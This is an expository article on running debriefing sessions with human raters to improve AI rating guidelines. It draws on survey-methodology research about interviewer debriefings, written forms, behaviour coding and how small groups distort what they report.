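Recording the session captures exchanges too fast to write down and guards against faulty memory if the report is written later. But transcription can take so long that the results come too late to affect the revision. The handbook therefore recommends a designated note-taker even when a recorder is running, with the recording as a backup for important or hurried passages. Automatic transcription has removed most of the delay since 1983, but a note-taker is still useful for recording which item the group was looking at when someone said "this one", or that four people nodded.

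Innovations for Poverty Action has the leader ask participants explicitly for permission to record, and rely on notes if they refuse. Raters have more reason to refuse than most people, since an employer who fines them for errors could use the recording against them. The leader should say who will hear the recording and be able to promise that the raters' supervisors won't.

Debriefing notes can also be wrong. In *FigSIM* (2026), a project on memes about suicide, four raters independently labelled two pilot batches of 50 memes and met regularly to resolve disagreements. One rater wrote a description of each meme and a summary of the discussion, and a second reviewed and approved both. The team warns against treating these notes as the correct reasoning for each label, because they were written to clarify how the raters had interpreted the memes.

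After the sessions, the organisers should summarise the main results and what they imply for the revision as soon as possible. According to the handbook, teams often revise a questionnaire after a test without documenting the exact changes or the reasons for them. Other designers then can't learn from the experience, and nobody can tell whether the debriefing had any effect. Raters will also want to know what came of the problems they explained.

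For AI projects, Tseng and colleagues add that managers should keep a dated, written record of any guidance they give during a debrief. They also recommend announcing changes to all raters in writing, with the date each takes effect. Otherwise, raters who missed the meeting wouldn't know about the new rule. Tseng and colleagues distinguish "updates", which clarify a guideline without affecting earlier labels, from "modifications", which change a rule and so call earlier labels into question. This distinction can be hard to apply, because if half of the raters read an ambiguous sentence one way and half the other, even clarifying it makes half of their earlier labels wrong.

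### Choosing the leader

The leader should know the instrument well enough to recognise important remarks and be someone the participants trust enough to make them. The leader also has to keep the discussion on the subject and draw out timid people as well as forceful ones. According to the handbook, one person may not have all these qualities.

A designer who leads the session knows the most about the guidelines. If a rater mentions in passing that stories are "obviously fine", a designer who spent a week arguing with colleagues over whether violent fiction should count as harmful will realise at once that the guideline doesn't convey what they decided. But designers may become defensive, which discourages further criticism, or steer participants into confirming what the designers already believe. For example, a designer who suspects that a rule is too long might ask "Did you find this rule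 too long?", and most of the group will politely agree.

FireRescue1, a trade publication for firefighters, describes a review session derailed by its leader's defensiveness. After a fatal fire in an apartment building, the officer who had commanded the response also led the review. He congratulated everyone on limiting the deaths to one, then paused without inviting comments. When another officer asked about confusion over the water supply at the scene, the commander accused that officer of failing to secure their own. The room fell silent, and the session ended soon afterwards. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how a single defensive reply can stop everyone present from raising problems.

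Participants may speak more freely with a supervisor they know, but supervisors also enforce the rules. A field supervisor who constantly reminds interviewers to read each question exactly as written is poorly placed to ask how they reworded it. In AI work, a rater who has quietly ignored a rule because it produced absurd labels has information the designer needs, but is unlikely to share it with the person who checks their accuracy.

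Training leaders can reduce this problem but not remove it. *Using focus groups to understand causes for morale decline after introducing change* describes discussions among trainee doctors at a hospital, led by chief residents. The researchers spent considerable time teaching these leaders to ask neutral questions. They believed that the trainees had spoken honestly, though the discussions alone can't show what went unsaid. They also acknowledged that the trainees might have felt pressure to attend, which could have inhibited criticism.

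An outsider doesn't have to enforce the rules or defend the wording. The Government of British Columbia's *Debrief after an emergency* recommends an unbiased, experienced and preferably external leader, and Krueger wants someone without power over the participants. But an outsider may miss the significance of the remark about stories and move on to the next topic.

For most rating guidelines, an outsider should probably lead the session, with a designer in the room and the raters' supervisor absent. A designer can pass the leader a note when the leader lacks some knowledge, but it is much harder to make raters forget that a supervisor leading the session controls their pay. The outsider can be a researcher from another team in the same organisation, who can learn where the guideline is difficult by labelling 30 or 40 responses beforehand. In a very small project, the designer may be the only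 available leader, and should then collect written forms first and ask a colleague to lead the discussion of any passage the designer feels protective about.

### What designers do when someone else leads

The handbook suggests that designers' involvement can determine how much the results influence the revision, and it recommends that they attend as observers or take a limited part. Designers understand a problem better by attending than by reading a summary. A designer who reads that "raters found rule 4 unclear" may only add an example, but one who has watched five experienced raters interpret rule 4 in five different ways will probably rewrite it.

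Designers also need to explain what the instrument is for, because raters can't tell whether a rule is failing unless they know what it should achieve. Some of the raters' questions can be answered only by the designer. The World Bank asks survey designers to be on standby during training so that trainers can bring them uncertain points every day. In a debriefing, the designer should wait to explain a passage until the raters have described how they understood it, because some raters who hear the official meaning first will believe they had understood it that way all along.

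Decisions about what to change should come after the meeting. Krueger recommends this for group discussions in general, because the people in one session have not heard what other groups reported. WHO has participants agree on next steps before they leave, which makes sense for colleagues who will carry out the steps themselves, but raters usually have no authority over a guideline. Tseng and colleagues want one person, or at most one team, to write all the changes so that the document stays consistent. Engineers and product managers should still review each change and explicitly approve any that would invalidate earlier labels.

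### Talking to raters one at a time

A supervisor or researcher can also debrief people individually, in person or by telephone, following the same outline each time. According to the handbook, these meetings are more useful for checking and supporting interviewers than for improving a questionnaire, because people choose different problems to bring up. If only one of ten interviewers mentions a confusing question, the designer may conclude that the problem is minor, even if the other nine had the same trouble but talked about something else. In a group, one person's remark prompts the others to say whether they had the same problem.

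Studies of other kinds of feedback suggest that individual interviews yield more per person than group discussions. *Revealing barriers and facilitators to use a new genetic test* reports an average of 1.9 relevant factors per interviewee and 0.9 per group member. The totals were similar, with 29 different factors from the interviews and 30 from the groups, and each method missed some factors. If the averages are these totals divided by the number of people, it took about 15 interviewees or 33 group members to identify roughly 30 factors.

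*Participatory methods used in the evaluation of medical devices* likewise found that interviews produced more themes, while groups took less time. Some earlier studies had found similar numbers of themes from both methods, which the researchers suggest was because those studies had many more people in groups than in interviews. One had 310 people in 40 groups and 40 people in interviews. None of this research concerned faults in a rating guideline, so it gives only a rough idea of how the two methods would compare for raters.

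Individual conversations are especially useful for finding out why two raters labeled the same item differently. Tseng and colleagues recommend asking each rater how they interpreted and applied the guideline. If the two meet first, the less confident one may adopt the other's explanation. Private conversations are also better for sensitive matters, as long as the interviewer is not the rater's supervisor.

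A project can use both individual and group sessions. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), people judged AI-written summaries of meetings. The researchers met each rater individually after the first five samples to clear up confusion. They then held a group meeting to deal with differences in understanding, and afterwards reviewed each rater's work individually again. A team with little time could hold one group session, then briefly call anyone who said very little.

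### An illustrative agenda

In this invented example, twelve raters have spent four days labelling AI responses under the guideline "Mark a response as harmful if it could help someone injure another person." Two days later they meet for two and a half hours. A researcher from another team leads the session, a colleague takes notes, and the guideline's designer sits to one side. The raters' supervisor does not attend. The raters received the outline the day before, and each has a laptop showing the responses they labelled.

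| Minutes | Who speaks | Questions and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Leader | "We are testing the guideline, and nobody will use today's discussion to score your work." The leader explains who will hear the recording and asks for permission to make it. The designer gives only a name and a job title. |
| 10–25 | Each rater in turn, for about a minute | "A friend starts this job on Monday. What would you warn them about?" |
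| 25–35 | Any rater | "Without looking at your screen, which responses do you remember having trouble with?" |
| 35–45 | Nobody | Each rater labels four new responses and writes down the words in the guideline that decided each label. |
| 45–80 | Raters, starting with those who chose the less common label | "What did you take the guideline to mean here? What would have to change in the response for you to label it differently?" |
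| 80–90 | Break | The designer gives the leader written questions. |
| 90–120 | Any rater, then those who have said least | "When did you have to decide what 'could help' meant? Did 'injure' include frightening someone? What did you do when the only person at risk was the user?" |
| 120–130 | Nobody | The leader displays a list of the problems so far. Each rater writes down how many of their last 20 responses each problem affected. |
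| 130–142 | Designer, then raters | "This is what I wanted the rule to do. Which of your labels would change? Where would the new rule still leave you guessing?" |
| 142–150 | Note-taker, then any rater | The note-taker reads out the list of problems. "What is missing or wrong?" The leader says when everyone will receive the summary. |

The questions about a friend and about remembered trouble are adapted from ones the Census Bureau asked interviewers on its Consumer Expenditure Survey. The written estimates follow the Bureau's suggestion to have the group identify a problem first and then ask each person separately how often it occurred. These estimates depend on memory, so the designer should use them to decide what to investigate first rather than as measurements.

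Each of the four new responses tests a different part of the guideline. The first explains how to sharpen a kitchen knife. The second is a cleaning guide that warns readers never to mix bleach with ammonia because the fumes are poisonous. The third is a scene from a thriller in which a character tampers with a car, with no technical detail. The fourth is a threatening message to a former partner, which might terrify its recipient without causing physical injury.

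Suppose seven of the twelve mark the cleaning guide as harmful. The leader first asks the other five to explain their choice. They say that a safety warning protects people and that the same information is on the bottle. The seven reply that the guideline uses the word "could", and a malicious reader could misuse the warning. Both groups followed the instructions carefully, and neither knew that the other existed. In the written estimates, the raters say that similar doubts affected 24 of their last 240 judgments, or 10%.

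The note-taker's entry for the summary might read, "Seven raters counted any possible misuse as 'could help', and five counted only help beyond an ordinary safety warning. This disagreement affects an estimated 10% of recent judgments. The bleach response is an example." The entry also has blank spaces for the designer's decision, the reason for it, the date it takes effect and the earlier labels that need checking. The designer fills these in after reading the summaries from the other sessions, and the whole team of raters receives the completed entry with the revised guideline.

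## What does group discussion find that written reports and other tests miss?

In the early 1970s, a group of survey interviewers both discussed a questionnaire and listed its faults in writing, so the two methods can be compared directly. DeMaio, main author of the debriefing chapter in the 1983 federal handbook, describes the results of each.

### The Consumer Expenditure Survey debriefing

The US Census Bureau ran the 1972–73 Consumer Expenditure Survey to supply data for the cost-of-living index. Interviewers visited each household five times with a long questionnaire that covered expenses from mortgage payments to furniture. After the first year, the Bureau held three group discussions in different parts of the country with 21 interviewers, most of whom had worked in all five rounds. The discussions lasted about four hours. A specialist in questionnaire design and an assistant led each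 one.

The outline had ten topics. The early ones were broad, such as how people remembered their purchases (for example, by month, by the weather or by how close it was to payday). At the sixth topic, the interviewers opened the questionnaire and filled in an evaluation form that listed its 27 sections. They circled any section that had caused problems and wrote the numbers of the problem questions beside it. Two researchers later summarised the recordings independently, reconciled their differences and classified the problems by type.

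In discussion, the interviewers explained why respondents had difficulty and suggested remedies, which they had not done on the forms. They also raised problems that the form did not cover. They suspected, from what they had seen in people's homes, that some households were leaving out certain kinds of spending. For example, an interviewer might notice a new television that the respondent had not mentioned. No question had given the respondent trouble, so the interviewer had no question number to write down.

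The forms were better for locating and counting problems. In the discussion, interviewers said respondents struggled with the vocabulary of the section on home-ownership costs, but on the forms the interviewers identified the exact questions. They also wrote down some problems that nobody mentioned in the discussion. DeMaio suggests that time may have run short, the conversation may have moved on abruptly, or people may have forgotten the problem or been too unassertive to raise it. Because every interviewer completed a form, the researchers could also count how many had trouble with each question.

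Most of the changes that the interviewers proposed were small and practical. They wanted to replace "vehicle registration tags" with "license plates", and to add "such as a security deposit" to a question about refundable deposits. They suggested combining questions on the same topic from different visits, because some respondents had checked their records before a later visit, discovered that an earlier answer was wrong, and felt trapped or embarrassed. They thought that some questions covered too long a period, and that switching between periods confused people. They also asked for larger wire loops in the binding, because the 11 by 16½ inch pages were awkward to turn.

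This comparison is a little unfair to the forms because they asked only which questions had caused difficulty. Interviewers therefore had little reason to write about causes or remedies, and adding "Why did this happen?" would have drawn out some of both. The interviewers also completed the forms after discussing five topics, so their answers were not independent of the discussion. DeMaio gives no totals, so the size of each method's advantage is unknown.

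Unlike a written form, a group discussion allows follow-up questions. When a rater calls a rule confusing, the discussion leader can ask which part is confusing and why.

### Designing a written evaluation form

Organisers can ask for one form at the end of the work or one for every interview. DeMaio considers separate forms more cumbersome but more precise. Someone summing up weeks of work may give too much weight to one memorable case, and people differ in what they mean by "some" and "most". Separate forms are less cumbersome in AI work, because a labelling platform can include a button for flagging a response and a box for a short reason. The form at the end can then list the rules in the guideline, and raters can note which ones caused trouble, on roughly how many responses, and what they did about it.

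Completing a form promptly doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. In the second year of the Consumer Expenditure Survey, interviewers completed a form about each of 10,122 respondents. Researchers matched 506 of these forms with follow-up interviews in which the respondents described their own behaviour. Interviewers' and respondents' accounts of whether the respondent had used records, such as receipts and cheque stubs, showed little consistency. Part of the discrepancy may come from the questions, which were similar but not identical. But the interviewers were also judging someone else's behaviour. A rater has better grounds for reporting "I guessed" than for reporting what the person who wrote a prompt probably wanted.

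A form has the usual faults of a questionnaire. Esposito and colleagues point out that interviewers may misread its questions, give the first acceptable answer that comes to mind, or write what they think the designers want to hear. A designer who wrote a confusing guideline could easily write a confusing form about it, so it is worth trying the form on two or three raters first.

### Checking interviewers' accounts against recordings

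Cannell and colleagues compared what interviewers said in a debriefing with recordings of their interviews. Two groups of interviewers tested the same 60 health questions by telephone, and each group then held a debriefing. The first group had six interviewers, who did ten interviews each. For this group, researchers used behaviour coding, which means going through interviews and noting every sign of trouble, such as an interviewer misreading a question or a respondent asking what it means. They then checked whether the questions interviewers complained about were the ones with the most trouble on the recordings.

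The table shows the results for three kinds of problem. The chance column shows how many matches someone would average by naming the same number of questions at random. The last column gives the agreement between the two groups' debriefings.

| Problem | Questions raised by the first group | Matches with the worst questions on the recordings | Matches expected by chance | Agreement between the two debriefings (kappa) |
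|---|---|---|---|---|
| The interviewer misread the question | 10 | 3 | 1.7 | 0.05 |
| The respondent interrupted the question | 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| The respondent asked for clarification, sounded unsure or gave an inadequate answer | 34 | 26 | 19.3 | Between 0.41 and 0.59 |

Interviewers were good at reporting interruptions, which are hard to miss, but little better than chance at identifying the questions they had misread. A likely reason, according to the Census Bureau, is that experienced interviewers routinely reword awkward questions and may not realise it. Raters may do the same with a clumsy rule. If a guideline says to penalise "unwarranted verbosity relative to the informational requirements of the query", a rater will soon apply "too long" instead and may not think to mention it.

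For respondents' difficulties, 26 matches out of 34 is only about seven more than guessing would produce, because interviewers said that more than half of the questions caused such difficulties. Some of the mismatches may result from the coding rather than from interviewers' mistakes. An interviewer might stumble over an awkward question once and remember it, while the recordings show few errors overall. Cannell and colleagues also studied only two debriefings, and they warn that their way of scoring the discussions affected some results.

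The discussions made it hard to tell how common a problem was. Interviewers said "some" or "many" instead of giving numbers, and often did not distinguish what had happened from what they thought could happen. An interviewer who asked "What's a health professional?" might have meant that several respondents did not know, or that the interviewer found the term unclear. Others who agreed might have had the same experience or only suspected the same problem.

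Some problems appeared only in the interviewers' written comments. One question asked whether something definitely increases, probably increases, probably does not increase or definitely does not increase a person's chances of heart disease. One interviewer wrote that respondents answered only "definitely", which could mean either of two opposite answers. Nobody mentioned this in the debriefing, though the interviewers may have assumed that the designers would read the written comments anyway.

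The two groups sometimes reported different faults in the same question. One question asked how many days a week a person needs to exercise to strengthen the heart and lungs. The first group said respondents felt uninformed and sometimes answered "every other day". The second said respondents asked what "strengthen" meant and did not realise the question was about an average person. A designer who heard only the first group might add an answer box for "every other day" without clarifying the question's wording.

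Cannell and colleagues suggest several improvements. The leader can ask whether a comment describes something that happened or something the speaker expects. Before the trial, supervisors can play interviewers a recording that contains known problems and see which ones each person misses. An equivalent for raters would be a short guideline with a few planted faults. The designers can also count problems by another method first, then use the debriefing to find out why the most common ones occur.

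### Combining forms and focus groups

Esposito and Hess were probably answering criticism from Cannell and colleagues when they proposed combining focus groups with a questionnaire in 1992, since Esposito's team had modelled its behaviour coding on that work. A questionnaire addresses two of the weaknesses that Cannell and colleagues had found. Every interviewer answers every question, so fewer problems go unmentioned, and the designer can count the answers. The focus groups then provide the explanations.

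The proposal grew out of the trial of the Current Population Survey, which compared the existing questionnaire with two new versions. The first phase covered about 72,000 people and was meant to choose the best questions from all three versions. About ten weeks in, the team gave all 77 interviewers a questionnaire, and 68 returned it. The team also held six focus groups of eight to ten interviewers over three months. Both the questionnaire and the focus groups started with general preferences, such as which version flowed best, then moved to individual questions.

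The focus groups revealed a drawback that the questionnaires had missed. On the questionnaires, interviewers clearly preferred a new procedure in which the computer displayed a person's job details from the previous month, so the interviewer only had to confirm them. In the focus groups, interviewers said that respondents often complained about answering the same questions every month, and that some interviewers responded that confidentiality rules made the earlier answers unavailable. This explanation sounded false when the same interviewer then read out last month's job details. The team concluded that training could solve the problem by giving interviewers a better explanation.

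Interviewers' preferences were a poor guide to accuracy, however. One version had a single question about how many hours someone had worked in the previous week, and another had five. Interviewers preferred the single question because it was easier to ask. But respondents' answers and follow-up questions about their working week indicated that the five questions gave more accurate results, so the team overruled the interviewers. Raters would probably also prefer one overall score to five separate ones, so a designer should ask them what problems the longer version causes rather than which version they like.

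The interviewers also missed a misunderstanding that respondents did not notice themselves. The survey asked people with several jobs about their "main job" without defining it. The official definition was the job with the most hours, but when the team asked people how they had chosen their main job, only 63% of the answers matched that definition. None of the other methods, including the interviewer debriefings, had revealed any difficulty with the phrase.

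The team also learned from the answers themselves. When interviewers asked "How much does … earn per hour?", 11% of people refused to answer, compared with 6% when interviewers asked for the person's "hourly rate of pay on this job, before deductions of any kind". If raters have a "cannot judge" option, designers of rating guidelines can similarly compare how often raters choose it under different wordings. Such comparisons show which wording people resist, but finding out why requires asking them.

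Behaviour coding contributed less to this trial. Six researchers listened to interviews with 229 households and coded 4,646 exchanges, but these covered 201 questions, so many questions had too few exchanges for comparison. Of 44 comparisons between versions, six were statistically significant, and the team considered only one meaningful. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of the 44 would be significant by chance.

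### Cognitive interviews and expert panels

Behaviour coders look for visible signs of trouble, while a researcher running a cognitive interview tries to find out what a person is thinking as they answer. The person may think aloud, put the question into their own words or say how confident they are in the answer. The Census Bureau describes a food survey that asked whether an item eaten the day before had ever been in the respondent's home. Researchers asked people to paraphrase the question and found that they thought it was about that type of food, such as hamburgers in general, rather than the particular hamburger they had eaten. The Bureau says that as few as 15 such interviews can reveal major problems.

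A researcher could use the same method with a rater, who would think aloud while labeling ten AI responses. The researcher could then hear if the rater had replaced a long rule with "too long". But this takes a researcher's time for each rater, and the raters don't hear from each other. Thinking aloud may also change how carefully someone works.

An expert panel is a small group of specialists who review an instrument for faults without collecting new data from users. The later audits of coding benchmarks showed how much such reviewers can miss, but panels are quick and can consider cases that no user has encountered yet.

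Presser and Blair (1994) compared these methods by applying each more than once to a single questionnaire. Expert panels identified the most problems, while behaviour coding gave the most consistent results across trials. Conventional pretests and behaviour coding were the main ways of finding problems for interviewers. Expert panels and cognitive interviews were better at finding questions whose answers would be hard to analyse. Different people served on the expert panels and conducted the cognitive interviews, so some of the differences between methods may be differences between people. The study included interviewer debriefing only as part of the conventional pretest, in which interviewers also conduct interviews, so it can't isolate what the discussion added.

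A longer list of problems may be less reliable. Presser and colleagues describe an experiment in which Conrad and Blair (2004) compared two styles of cognitive interview. Four experienced interviewers probed however they liked, while four less experienced ones probed only when a respondent showed explicit signs of trouble. The first group identified many more problems. But when trained coders read the transcripts, they agreed with one another and with the interviewers less often about the first group's problems than about the second group's. Agreement was low for both styles. A debriefing leader who keeps asking what else was wrong until participants have nothing to add may likewise collect a long list of problems that other people wouldn't agree on.

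### Do the methods pick out the same flaws?

People who test a questionnaire with different methods often disagree about which questions are faulty, and even more about what is wrong with them. Presser and colleagues report a study in which DeMaio and Landreth (2004) gave the same questionnaire to three organisations. At each one, two interviewers each conducted five cognitive interviews using their usual techniques. Three experts reviewed the questionnaire separately. The organisations found different numbers of problems, and these overlapped only modestly. The experts and the interviewers agreed much more about which questions were faulty than about why.

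This resembles what happened with the exercise question in Cannell and colleagues' two debriefings. Designers can be more confident in a debriefing's ability to show which items need attention than in its diagnosis of what is wrong with them. They should check the diagnosis against actual labels or with a second group before rewriting anything. Recordings may also help. In DeMaio and Landreth's study, the only organisation that relied on notes and memory instead of reviewing its tapes found the fewest problems and agreed least with the experts.

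Van der Zouwen and Smit (2004) used a survey of elderly people to compare two kinds of behaviour coding with four methods that required no interviews, including a review by five experts. The two kinds of behaviour coding gave very similar results, and three of the other four methods largely agreed with one another. But behaviour coding found very different problems from the methods without interviews. Van der Zouwen and Smit attribute this to the fact that reviewers identify potential problems with a question, while behaviour coders observe the problems that occur in interviews.

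Debriefing falls between these two, because participants report what went wrong and also speculate about what might. The speculation is useful for finding problems, since a rater who has labelled hundreds of responses is well placed to imagine a harder case. It is a weakness only when the designer treats it as evidence of how often something happens.

Participants may disagree partly because they have different ideas of what counts as a problem. Presser and colleagues ask whether a question is faulty if it is awkward to ask but obtains accurate answers. Similarly, a rater who must scroll through three pages to find the right rule will call the guideline bad, while a designer who sees accurate labels may call it fine. The leader can reduce this confusion by asking participants whether each problem slowed the work, made the labels less accurate, or both.

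### Evidence that predicted problems occur in real use

Forsyth, Rothgeb and Willis (2004) tested whether the faults researchers find in a questionnaire beforehand cause trouble in the real survey. They examined an 83-item questionnaire using an informal expert review, a coded checklist of common faults, and cognitive interviews. Once the questionnaire was in use, they measured how it performed through behaviour coding and interviewers' ratings.

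Questions that the team had expected to cause problems for interviewers or respondents did so more often than other questions, on both measures. People were also more likely to leave a question unanswered if the team had predicted that the answer would be hard to remember or uncomfortable to give. Presser and colleagues conclude that the combination of methods predicted problems in the field well.

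Debriefing was not one of the three methods, so this result supports testing in advance more than it supports group discussion. A direct test for AI guidelines would be fairly simple. After a debriefing, the designer could record which rules the raters expect to cause trouble, then have different raters label one more batch with the guideline unchanged. If the predictions were good, the second group would disagree or choose "cannot judge" more often on responses that depended on those rules.

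Response time is another possible measure. Draisma and Dijkstra (2004) compared survey answers with information from another source and found that people took longer to give inaccurate answers. Labelling platforms can easily record response times. But a long pause can also mean that someone is thinking carefully, so designers would do better to discuss the slowest responses in a debriefing than to treat them as errors.

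### Why small groups miss rare flaws

A group can report only what at least one member has noticed. If each of n people has the same probability p of noticing a flaw, and each person's chance does not depend on whether the others notice it, the probability that at least one of them does is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability that everyone misses the flaw. If each person has a 10% chance of noticing it, the probability that all 12 members of a group miss it is 0.9¹², or 28%, so the group finds it 72% of the time. The 21 interviewers from the Consumer Expenditure Survey would find it 89% of the time, and it would take 29 people to reach 95%.

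| Chance that each person notices | 5 people | 12 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 46% | 66% |
| 10% | 41% | 72% | 89% |
| 20% | 67% | 93% | 99% |
| 40% | 92% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The table helps explain why researchers in different fields disagree about sample size. Blair, Conrad and colleagues (2006), who studied sample sizes for cognitive interviews, note that research on software usability uniformly supports small samples. Five people are enough to find a flaw that 40% of users would notice, but they are likely to miss one that only 5% would notice, and a rare flaw in a safety guideline can matter more than a common one. Blair and colleagues also distinguish the number of different problems from the number of times people encounter them. If twelve raters all complain about the same sentence, they have found one problem, and their agreement doesn't show how many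 others remain.

The independence assumption rarely holds exactly. Suppose a flaw affects only responses in Spanish, and a company has two equally large offices, one of which labels all the Spanish. Each rater in that office has a 20% chance of noticing the flaw and raters in the other office have no chance, so the average is still 10%. If the organiser picks one office at random and invites 12 people from it, the chance that at least one of them notices the flaw is 93% for the Spanish-labelling office and zero for the other, an average of 47%. Inviting six people from each office raises the chance to 74%.

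Like expert reviewers, raters with the same training can all miss the same problem. If a supervisor has told everyone that "injure" includes hurting someone's feelings, no one will notice that the guideline doesn't say so, however large the group.

Participants must also report what they notice. If each person has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw, but half of those who notice it don't mention it because they forget or feel group pressure to stay quiet, the effective chance falls to 5%. A group of twelve then has a 46% chance of reporting the flaw, rather than 72%. A written form submitted before the session can recover some of the difference.

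Raters have an advantage over survey interviewers because they usually see many more cases. If a flaw affects one case in 50, an interviewer who conducts ten interviews has an 18% chance of encountering it, while a rater who labels 400 responses will almost certainly encounter it, about eight times on average. The rater still has to recognise the flaw and remember it later, which is a good reason to let raters flag responses as they work.

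Very rare flaws are easier to catch with a form sent to many raters, because a discussion large enough to have a good chance of catching them would be unmanageable. If only 1% of raters would notice a flaw, a group of 12 has an 11% chance of including one of them. If 200 raters all complete a form and report what they noticed, the chance that at least one reports the flaw is 87%. The designer can then invite whoever reported it to the next session, where the other raters can look at the same response and say how they would have labelled it.

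## How do groups distort what they report, and what reduces the distortion?

Group discussion can hide some flaws and exaggerate others. A rater who noticed a flaw may never mention it because a colleague does most of the talking, or because the rater forgets it while waiting to speak. Another rater may complain about a flaw that never bothered them because everyone else seems to think it is serious.

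Bischoping and Dykema (1999), in *Toward a Social Psychological Programme for Improving Focus Group Methods*, looked for research on how much this matters when people meet to test a questionnaire, but found fewer than ten studies that systematically compared ways of running focus groups. They turned instead to social psychology studies of small groups solving logic puzzles, reaching verdicts and getting to know one another. Findings from such groups are more useful for predicting which distortions will occur in a debriefing than how large they will be.

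### Unequal speaking and status

The psychologist Robert Bales measured how members of small groups divided the talking. In groups of four, the shares were roughly 30%, 30%, 25% and 15%. In groups of eight, the most active person took about 40% of the turns, the second about 25%, the next five about 6% each and the least active about 4%. If all turns were equally long, the most active of eight raters would talk for 48 minutes of a two-hour debriefing and the least active for less than five. Part of the difference between group sizes is a statistical artefact, because each person's share is harder to measure reliably in a larger group, but size still mattered in a later calculation that allowed for this.

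These patterns form quickly. Bischoping and Dykema cite a study in which how much someone spoke in the first minute was among the strongest predictors of how much they spoke afterwards. A leader who waits half an hour to encourage quiet people may be too late, so it helps to start by giving each rater a short turn. Bales also found that the least active members tended to address one another, while the dominant ones addressed the whole group. A quiet exchange between two raters may therefore contain a report that the leader needs to hear.

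Status can also give some people more influence in a group. In a 1965 experiment with mock juries, registered voters listened to a recorded trial and agreed on a verdict. Men and people in higher-status occupations spoke more, and the other jurors considered them more helpful. In a debriefing, raters may defer to a colleague with a doctorate on a rule about medical advice, even if someone else labelled most of the medical responses. The leader can counter this by introducing people by what they worked on. Bischoping and Dykema point to research suggesting that raising the standing of women in a group can reduce the effect of sex on who speaks, and this might work for other kinds of status too.

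Separating people by sex or background is a less certain remedy. In mixed groups, women tend to speak less than men, but men disclose less about themselves when no women are present. In one experiment, half of the all-male groups refused to do a task that required intimate disclosure, although rating guidelines seldom call for such disclosure. Diversity can also help. In another experiment, ethnically diverse groups produced better ideas than groups of only white Americans, although members of the diverse groups liked one another less. Bischoping and Dykema warn that researchers who look for differences between the sexes may overstate them, and that a forceful or reticent personality may matter more than sex.

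Smaller groups are a simpler remedy. One focus-group researcher argued that groups of six are easier to lead than groups of eight or twelve. If the organisers split twelve raters into two groups of six, the designer still hears from all twelve.

### Ideas lost while waiting to speak

Psychologists who study brainstorming compare real groups with nominal groups, in which people work alone and a researcher pools their ideas and removes duplicates. Nominal groups almost always produce more unique ideas than real groups of the same size. According to the research that Bischoping and Dykema review, they produce nearly twice as many.

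In 1987, Diehl and Stroebe found that a significant part of the loss came from blocking, in which people struggled to think of new ideas while remembering old ones, listening to others and working out when to speak. They also tested other explanations, such as people doing less when others can do the work for them, or worrying about what the group will think. In later experiments, they tried giving people pencil and paper, organising a list of speakers, and giving members of real and nominal groups equal time, but none of these solved the problem. Other researchers found that members also match their output to what they see others contribute, so a group that starts slowly tends to stay slow.

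Raters therefore need to make their lists before anyone starts talking, for example on the written forms that many teams use alongside discussion. Taking notes during the meeting is probably not enough.

Fern's 1982 experiments came closer to a debriefing, because the groups had to suggest research topics for a survey. Groups of eight produced more ideas than groups of four, but not twice as many. Pooled individual interviews produced more and better ideas than groups did, with or without a moderator. Discussion groups without a moderator produced as many ideas as groups with one.

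Later experiments found slightly more favorable results for moderators. In 1996, Offner and colleagues found that a facilitator did not raise a brainstorming group's output above that of a nominal group. Oxley and colleagues generally found the same, except that groups with highly trained facilitators outperformed nominal groups. Moderators may therefore help a good deal if they are thoroughly trained, but appointing an inexperienced person as leader may achieve little.

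In *Factors That Impact the Outcomes of Focus Group Sessions*, Asquith (1994) re-examined Fern's findings by having 96 people discuss their television habits in 12 groups of four, eight or twelve. People in larger groups contributed fewer ideas each, but group size accounted for only 6% of the variation between individuals. How involved people felt was a much better predictor. Asquith sensibly concludes that moderators should work to involve everyone, but participants rated their involvement afterwards and may have felt involved because they had talked a lot.

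A team can also bring people together while limiting how much they interact. *Focus versus nominal group interviews* compared ordinary focus groups with highly structured sessions of this kind, using groups of five, seven and ten. Participants suggested improvements to a service, and those in the structured sessions produced significantly more suggestions.

Debriefings may still be useful despite these results, because brainstorming experiments reward people for inventing as many ideas as possible, whereas raters have to recall and explain what happened. If one rater says that a rule failed and another works out why, a researcher counting ideas may record only one. In the Consumer Expenditure Survey, the interviewers' discussions supplied causes and remedies that their forms lacked. The experiments do suggest asking individuals to list problems separately before the group meets to explain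 them, a two-stage arrangement that Bischoping and Dykema recommend testing.

### Knowledge that only one member has

Even when everyone in a group speaks, they may discuss what they all already know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, demonstrated this with students who read about three invented candidates for student body president and then chose one in groups of four. Candidate A was designed to be the best, with eight attractive attributes, four neutral and four unattractive. The other two each had four attractive, eight neutral and four unattractive.

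In some groups, everyone read the full descriptions. In the others, each member read all four of A's unattractive attributes but only two of the eight attractive ones. Each member had a different two, so the group could have assembled the full description by talking. Stasser and Titus had told all the students that their information might differ.

Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose candidate A. Of the 38 groups whose members had to combine what they knew, only 18% did. About 23% of the individuals in those 38 groups had preferred A before the discussion, so talking did not correct most members' initial mistake. Afterwards, they remembered more of the winning candidate's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand.

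Stasser and Titus explain this partly by the number of people who could bring up each fact. Suppose every rater who knows of a problem has a 20% chance of mentioning it. If all twelve know of it, as with slow software, the chance that it comes up is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. If only one knows, as with the rule that fails only on responses about inheritance law, the chance is 20%. A designer may need several reports of problems that only one rater has seen to notice a pattern, because one rater's odd case in law and another's in medicine can come from the same missing definition.

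Later experiments also support the importance of information that only one person has. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what all three members knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed what a single member knew.

In *Process gains in group decision making*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011) found that groups failed because they exchanged too little information overall, rather than because they favoured what everyone knew. Some groups also failed when nothing was wrong with the discussion. Under either explanation, a leader has reason to get more of the individual reports into the open, but if Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt are right, merely cutting short the common complaints would not help.

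Groups do not always fail at such tasks. In an experiment reported in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024), 23 of 44 groups found the best candidate for a university post. The members had taken notes beforehand and knew there was a single best candidate. The successful groups did not talk for detectably longer than the others, so extra time alone may not help.

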